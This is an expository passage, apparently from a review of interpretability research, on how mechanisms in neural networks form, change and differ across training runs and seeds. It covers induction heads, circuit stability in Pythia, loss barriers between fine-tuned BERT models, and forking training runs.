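Heads can also change roles in language models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To identify function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

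In Pythia models, many function vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early in training and fell as their scores for carrying the task rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the function vector mechanism. The order of events fits this idea, but some heads may be suited to both roles and learn the easier one first. Blocking induction in those heads early in training would help distinguish the two explanations.

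By the end of training, induction heads and function vector heads were mostly separate. The 12 models studied had between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and in seven of them, none of the top 2% of induction heads was also among the top 2% of function vector heads. Ablating function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on new tasks demonstrated by ten examples. Ablating induction heads also reduced it, but mostly because some of them were also function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating only the induction heads that weren't also function vector heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads.

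Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning differently, by how much the loss falls over a long text, so these results do not directly contradict theirs. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. A claim that induction heads still produce "in-context learning" at the end of training is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these abilities it refers to.

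### The same algorithm in different heads

Conversely, different heads can take over the same roles. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four tasks, including the task with two names, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried activity from a misleading prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

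After the circuit for the two-name task formed, some heads weakened in their roles or stopped performing them, and the circuit's size fluctuated. But its overall algorithm stayed the same, with some heads copying names to the output and others suppressing the repeated name. Similarly, in the task with years, heads that make the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "12" after "11", became less active while performance held up. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, though their parts could still change considerably late in training.

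The long period of stability that Tigges and colleagues report tells us little about how the model chose between names at step 2,000, so it need not conflict with Dahiya and Blondin's results, even though both come from the same task and some of the same models. The stability begins after the circuit has formed, while the lowest point of the dip came within the first 2% of training. Tigges and colleagues' method also looks for connections that support the right answer, so it is poorly suited to finding a mechanism that makes a model favour the wrong one. They warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model still does the task badly, are generally not meaningful.

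### Testing for persistence

A claim about the solution a network ends up with needs a test at the final checkpoint, and the right test depends on what is supposed to have persisted. Ablating a head can show whether the network still uses that head. But it could miss an algorithm that has survived, because other heads may now perform that head's role. To test for the algorithm, the researcher would have to search the final network again for parts that play the same roles.

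A researcher can test whether a part has kept its role by using inputs for which the old and new roles would produce different answers, as Singh and colleagues did by swapping the labels. She can also move the part between checkpoints. The second layer of Singh and colleagues' fully trained network worked almost unchanged in earlier checkpoints, so it had kept its function. Dahiya and Blondin's suppressing head greatly changed the early model's choices when moved into it, because the head had acquired a new function during training.

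A failed transplant is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions shift during training in Pythia, so a head from a later checkpoint could fail in an earlier model only because it reads features in the wrong directions, even if the head performs the same computation at both checkpoints.

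## Would another training run reach the same solution?

A mechanism that lasts to the end of one training run might never form in another. Suppose a researcher trains one network and sees it follow a surface rule first and a grammatical rule later. The training data may make that order inevitable, the architecture may favour it, or it may be an accident of the random seed. One run has only one dataset, one architecture and one seed, so she cannot tell which explanation is right. To find out, she would have to train more networks, varying one of the three while holding the others fixed.

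A rare outcome may not appear even in several runs. If 12% of runs reach a different solution, there is about a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) that none of ten runs will reach it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 24 runs.

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds assume the differences between runs are noise. That assumption makes sense for a claim about how transformers learn grammar, which should hold for any seed, but less sense for a claim about one model, whose behaviour may depend on details specific to its run.

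### Similar scores, different strategies

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared text classifiers that all started from the same pretrained BERT model. Each was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) or whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA). Within each task, the runs differed only in the order of the data and, on two of the three tasks, in the starting weights of a small output layer.

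On each task, the models fell into two clusters. The table gives each cluster's average score on familiar text and on a diagnostic test designed to expose shortcuts or poor generalisation. The tasks use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Familiar text: larger cluster | Familiar text: smaller cluster | Diagnostic test: larger cluster | Diagnostic test: smaller cluster |
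|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clusters differed most clearly on MNLI, where the smaller one contained 12 of 100 models. These models tended to classify a sentence as implying any other sentence made of the same words. The larger cluster made this mistake less often, but it more often treated a sentence as implying any clause inside it, such as taking "If the judge resigned, the lawyer celebrated" to imply that the judge resigned. Both clusters had learned shortcuts, and their scores on the usual test were almost the same. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model out of 48, which did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences.

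### The straight path between two networks

Juneja and colleagues found the clusters without using the diagnostic tests. They took two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, and measured the loss of the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here α runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 every weight is the average of its values in the two original networks. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B), the value the loss would have if it changed linearly from one end to the other.

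This definition can miss a bump in the middle of the line. If the losses along the line are 1.0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0, no point is worse than the ends, so the barrier is zero, yet the loss rises by 0.5 between the two low points. The researchers therefore used the largest barrier on any segment of the line, which they call the convexity gap, and grouped models with small gaps between them. They describe each group as occupying its own basin, a region of low loss.

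A barrier suggests, but doesn't prove, that two networks work differently. Averaging their weights should leave their parts working if both networks use them in the same way, but may break them otherwise. For example, in the two-weight network with a target product of 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same answers by the same method, except that the hidden activity has the opposite sign. Halfway between them is (0, 0), which always outputs zero, so the loss (ab − 1)² rises from 0 to 1. Renumbering a network's hidden units can also create a barrier without changing how the network works. Juneja and colleagues tried to match up the units of different models and found that the original order was already the best match, so renumbering probably doesn't explain the barriers between those models.

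The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both reproduce the shared value, and so does every mixture of them, because the weights always sum to 1. There is no barrier between the two networks, but one uses only x₁ and the other only x₂, so they output 1 and 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Loss measured on data like the training data can't reveal this difference, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal there.

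Scores on the diagnostic test also varied considerably within the larger MNLI cluster, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The researchers found curved paths between the clusters along which the loss stayed nearly constant, so the clusters are not completely separate. Grouping the models by the distance between their weights gave similarly clear clusters, so the barriers may partly reflect how far apart the weights had moved.

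### A separate solution or an earlier stage?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether models in the smaller cluster just needed more training by repeating the clustering on QQP at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models from the weaker cluster drifted towards the stronger one, but these had started near the boundary. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training continued, so those near the centre of the weaker cluster did not progress to the stronger strategy, at least within a normal fine-tuning run of three passes through the data.

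The researchers conclude that one can detect early which shortcut a model will end up using. The evidence would be stronger if they had made the same check on MNLI. On QQP, the clusters' average diagnostic scores differed by only about one point, so a model staying in its cluster may reveal little about its strategy.

### When the data leave the choice open

How much the seed matters can depend on the data. *Sometimes I am a Tree*, which found that clauses embedded in the middle of sentences favour grammatical rules, used 50 seeds for each mixture of training text. In one task, the model had to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A surface rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training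 data. The model also had to copy other statements word for word, and the researchers varied the grammar of those statements.

None of the 50 runs learned the correct rule when no copied statement had a clause embedded in the middle, but most runs did when every copied statement had one. With some mixtures of the two, the outcome depended on the seed. The runs that stabilized scored either 100% or 0% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so an average of 50% across them would not match the score of any single run.

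Other runs never settled. The researchers measured this by how much accuracy on those sentences changed between checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps:

TV = average of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous checkpoint|

A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of 0.6, while one that stays at either value has a TV of zero. Accuracy on familiar sentences was steady even in the most erratic runs. In an erratic run, the rule the network uses at the final checkpoint may depend on when training happened to stop.

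A model's score can be steady even if the model hasn't learned a general rule. When the copied statements had fewer than 5 distinct grammatical structures, training was stable, but the models handled only the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, accuracy swung up and down, and with 50 or more, the models reliably adopted a general rule.

Earlier research had found that transformers can follow the surface rule for a long time before switching to the grammatical one. *Sometimes I am a Tree* attributes this delay to competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. Without such competition, the model learned one of the rules straight away. Learning the surface rule first and the grammatical one later therefore seems to happen only with particular mixtures of data, but a researcher who saw it in one run could easily mistake it for a necessary stage in learning grammar.

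### Predicting the rule from attention

Differences between runs let researchers check which internal patterns accompany which solution. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to decide whether strings of brackets were valid. They varied the number of layers and attention heads and the strength of weight decay, and trained each combination with five sets of starting weights and three data orders.

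A network could succeed on the training data either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for the string "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but closes one that was never opened. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like this one, most networks followed one rule or the other.

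One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, so depth limited the possible solutions. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the other settings and the seed.

A few one-layer networks trained without weight decay instead accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, where it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Some networks that ended up counting had earlier matched the shortcut's accuracy on unfamiliar strings. So here, unlike in the centres of Juneja and colleagues' clusters, one group of finished networks may be stuck at a stage that others passed through. However, equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two groups made the same judgements.

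Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that distinguished positions by whether the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. This held for two-layer and three-layer networks separately, so it was not just an effect of depth.

The heads did not always help networks apply the nesting rule. When the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, networks with one type of head became worse at applying the rule to unfamiliar strings, but those with the more common type became better. The more common type was therefore a sign that a network used the nesting rule, even though it interfered with applying the rule. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so testing the ablation only on those strings would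 have made the attention patterns seem almost irrelevant.

The result provides a set of networks whose rules researchers have identified independently, which most of the evidence about training lacks. Researchers can use such a set to count how often a pattern occurs under each rule and estimate a likelihood ratio. The estimate would apply only to networks trained in a similar way.

It would also reveal little about how any one network works. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives examples of transformers that do well on bracket tasks even though all of their readable attention patterns are misleading. It also points out that if the weights in a network's final layer are all zero, the output is the same whatever the heads attend to.

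### Different routes through training

Two runs can also reach the same level of performance by different routes. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) mapped such routes in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats a series of measurements as coming from a system that moves between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

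For each task, Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different seeds. At every checkpoint, they computed 14 numbers that summarise the weights, such as their average, spread and overall size. The hidden Markov model then assigned each checkpoint to a state without any information about accuracy. The researchers chose the number of states by balancing the model's fit to held-out runs against its complexity.

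On addition modulo 113, the task that Nanda and colleagues studied, every run started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went directly from state 1 to state 3. Slower runs passed through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. The routes differed in how far the size of the weights fell after the network had memorised its training examples. It fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, and by either 0.59 or 2.08 during the first change of state on the slower routes.

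Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge more slowly, meaning they take longer to reach a chosen accuracy. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in convergence time on modular addition. The calculation used data from the whole run, so it was not a forecast. Some of the fit is also expected, since a run that converges late must spend longer in the states before convergence.

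The detours depended on the training set-up as well as the task. When the researchers added layer normalisation, which keeps the activity within each layer on a steady scale, and reduced the batch size, the network learned modular addition about 30 times faster and every run followed the same route. All 40 runs of an image classifier had also followed one route, but when the researchers removed its normalisation and the connections that carry activity past some layers, the runs split into a fast route and a slow one. Chance had a large effect only under some training set-ups.

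The states summarise the weights, so networks that take different routes may still have learned the same algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' five networks, for example, all used the trigonometric algorithm. A shared route also doesn't show that two networks learned the same features.

### Regularity across language models

Language models trained from scratch look much more consistent from run to run. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues changed both the starting weights and the way documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences. Accuracy usually followed nearly the same curve in runs of the same size, and in every case most of the improvement came after about step 1,000. The broad timing seen in a single Pythia run is therefore unlikely to be an accident of that run.

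Two of the 50 runs were exceptions, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. Their final accuracy differed from the average by more than two standard deviations on tasks that the models could do, and they were the only runs whose loss spiked during training. Someone with only one of the ten runs at this size would have had a one in five chance of unknowingly studying an outlier.

The regularity is also weaker for single answers. Agreement between the seed-0 run and other runs of the same size, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.7 around step 1,000. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. For questions with four equally popular options, 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Agreement may peak early because language models early in training rely heavily on how common each word is, which is nearly the same in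 every run. As they learn more, they have more ways to differ.

Probes for grammar and meaning gave similar scores at similar times in different runs, and the runs' internal patterns changed at a similar pace from one checkpoint to the next. But the probes compare a run with a set of labels, and the pace of change compares a run with itself, so two runs could match on both measurements while encoding the same information differently. Comparing features across runs is also difficult because the tool used to find them can introduce differences. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only their own random starting weights change.

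Agreement across seeds rules out chance as the main explanation for a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the task or the architecture. The PolyPythias all share one architecture and were trained on the same collection of text. Different model families also learn skills in a similar order, which is somewhat broader evidence, but those models are all transformers trained on overlapping kinds of text.

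### When does the outcome become fixed?

Comparing complete runs shows that outcomes differ, but not when the difference arises. To find out when, researchers can fork a run by copying one checkpoint and continuing training from it several times under different random conditions, such as a new order for the remaining data. If the copies reach different solutions, the outcome was not yet settled at that checkpoint. If many copies all reach the same solution, while runs from other starting points reach another, the outcome was probably settled before the fork. Forking at several checkpoints narrows down when this happened. With the outlying PolyPythias, for example, forking just before a loss spike would help show whether the weights were already likely to produce the spike or the next batches of text caused it.

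An outcome can become fixed long before the mechanism exists. In the two-weight network, gradient descent leads from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1) and from (−0.01, −0.01) to (−1, −1). Both networks output almost nothing at the start, but the signs of their weights already determine where they will end up. A random change of −0.05 to each weight would send the first network to the other solution. Once its weights have grown to 0.5, the same change would not affect where it ends up. Forking the run would correctly place the choice of solution in the early period, before the network had a working solution.

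Juneja and colleagues' classifiers all started from a single BERT checkpoint but ended up in different clusters, so BERT's original training had not determined which shortcut each would use. On CoLA, the output layers also started from the same weights and only the data order differed, yet one model in 48 still ended up outside the main cluster. In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues reported a different pattern for image classifiers. Networks that started from the same random weights ended up with barriers between them, but networks that started from the same pretrained model did not. The image classifiers' pretraining seems to have determined which basin the later runs would reach.

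Longer pretraining may change how much pretraining determines which solution fine-tuning reaches. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but had trained for longer. They found no clear clusters, and the models did better on the diagnostic test. RoBERTa's training also differed from BERT's in other ways, so its length may not explain these results.

The start of fine-tuning also seems to affect which solution a run reaches. In an experiment on MNLI, the researchers first trained only BERT's new output layer, with everything else frozen. This step has a single basin, so it should bring the runs to similar starting points before the rest of the network changes. When they trained all the weights, the barriers shrank and the clear clusters disappeared. This suggests that the runs normally diverge early in fine-tuning, while the output layer is still close to random.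 But training the output layer first may also leave the other weights with less far to move, which could shrink the barriers by itself.
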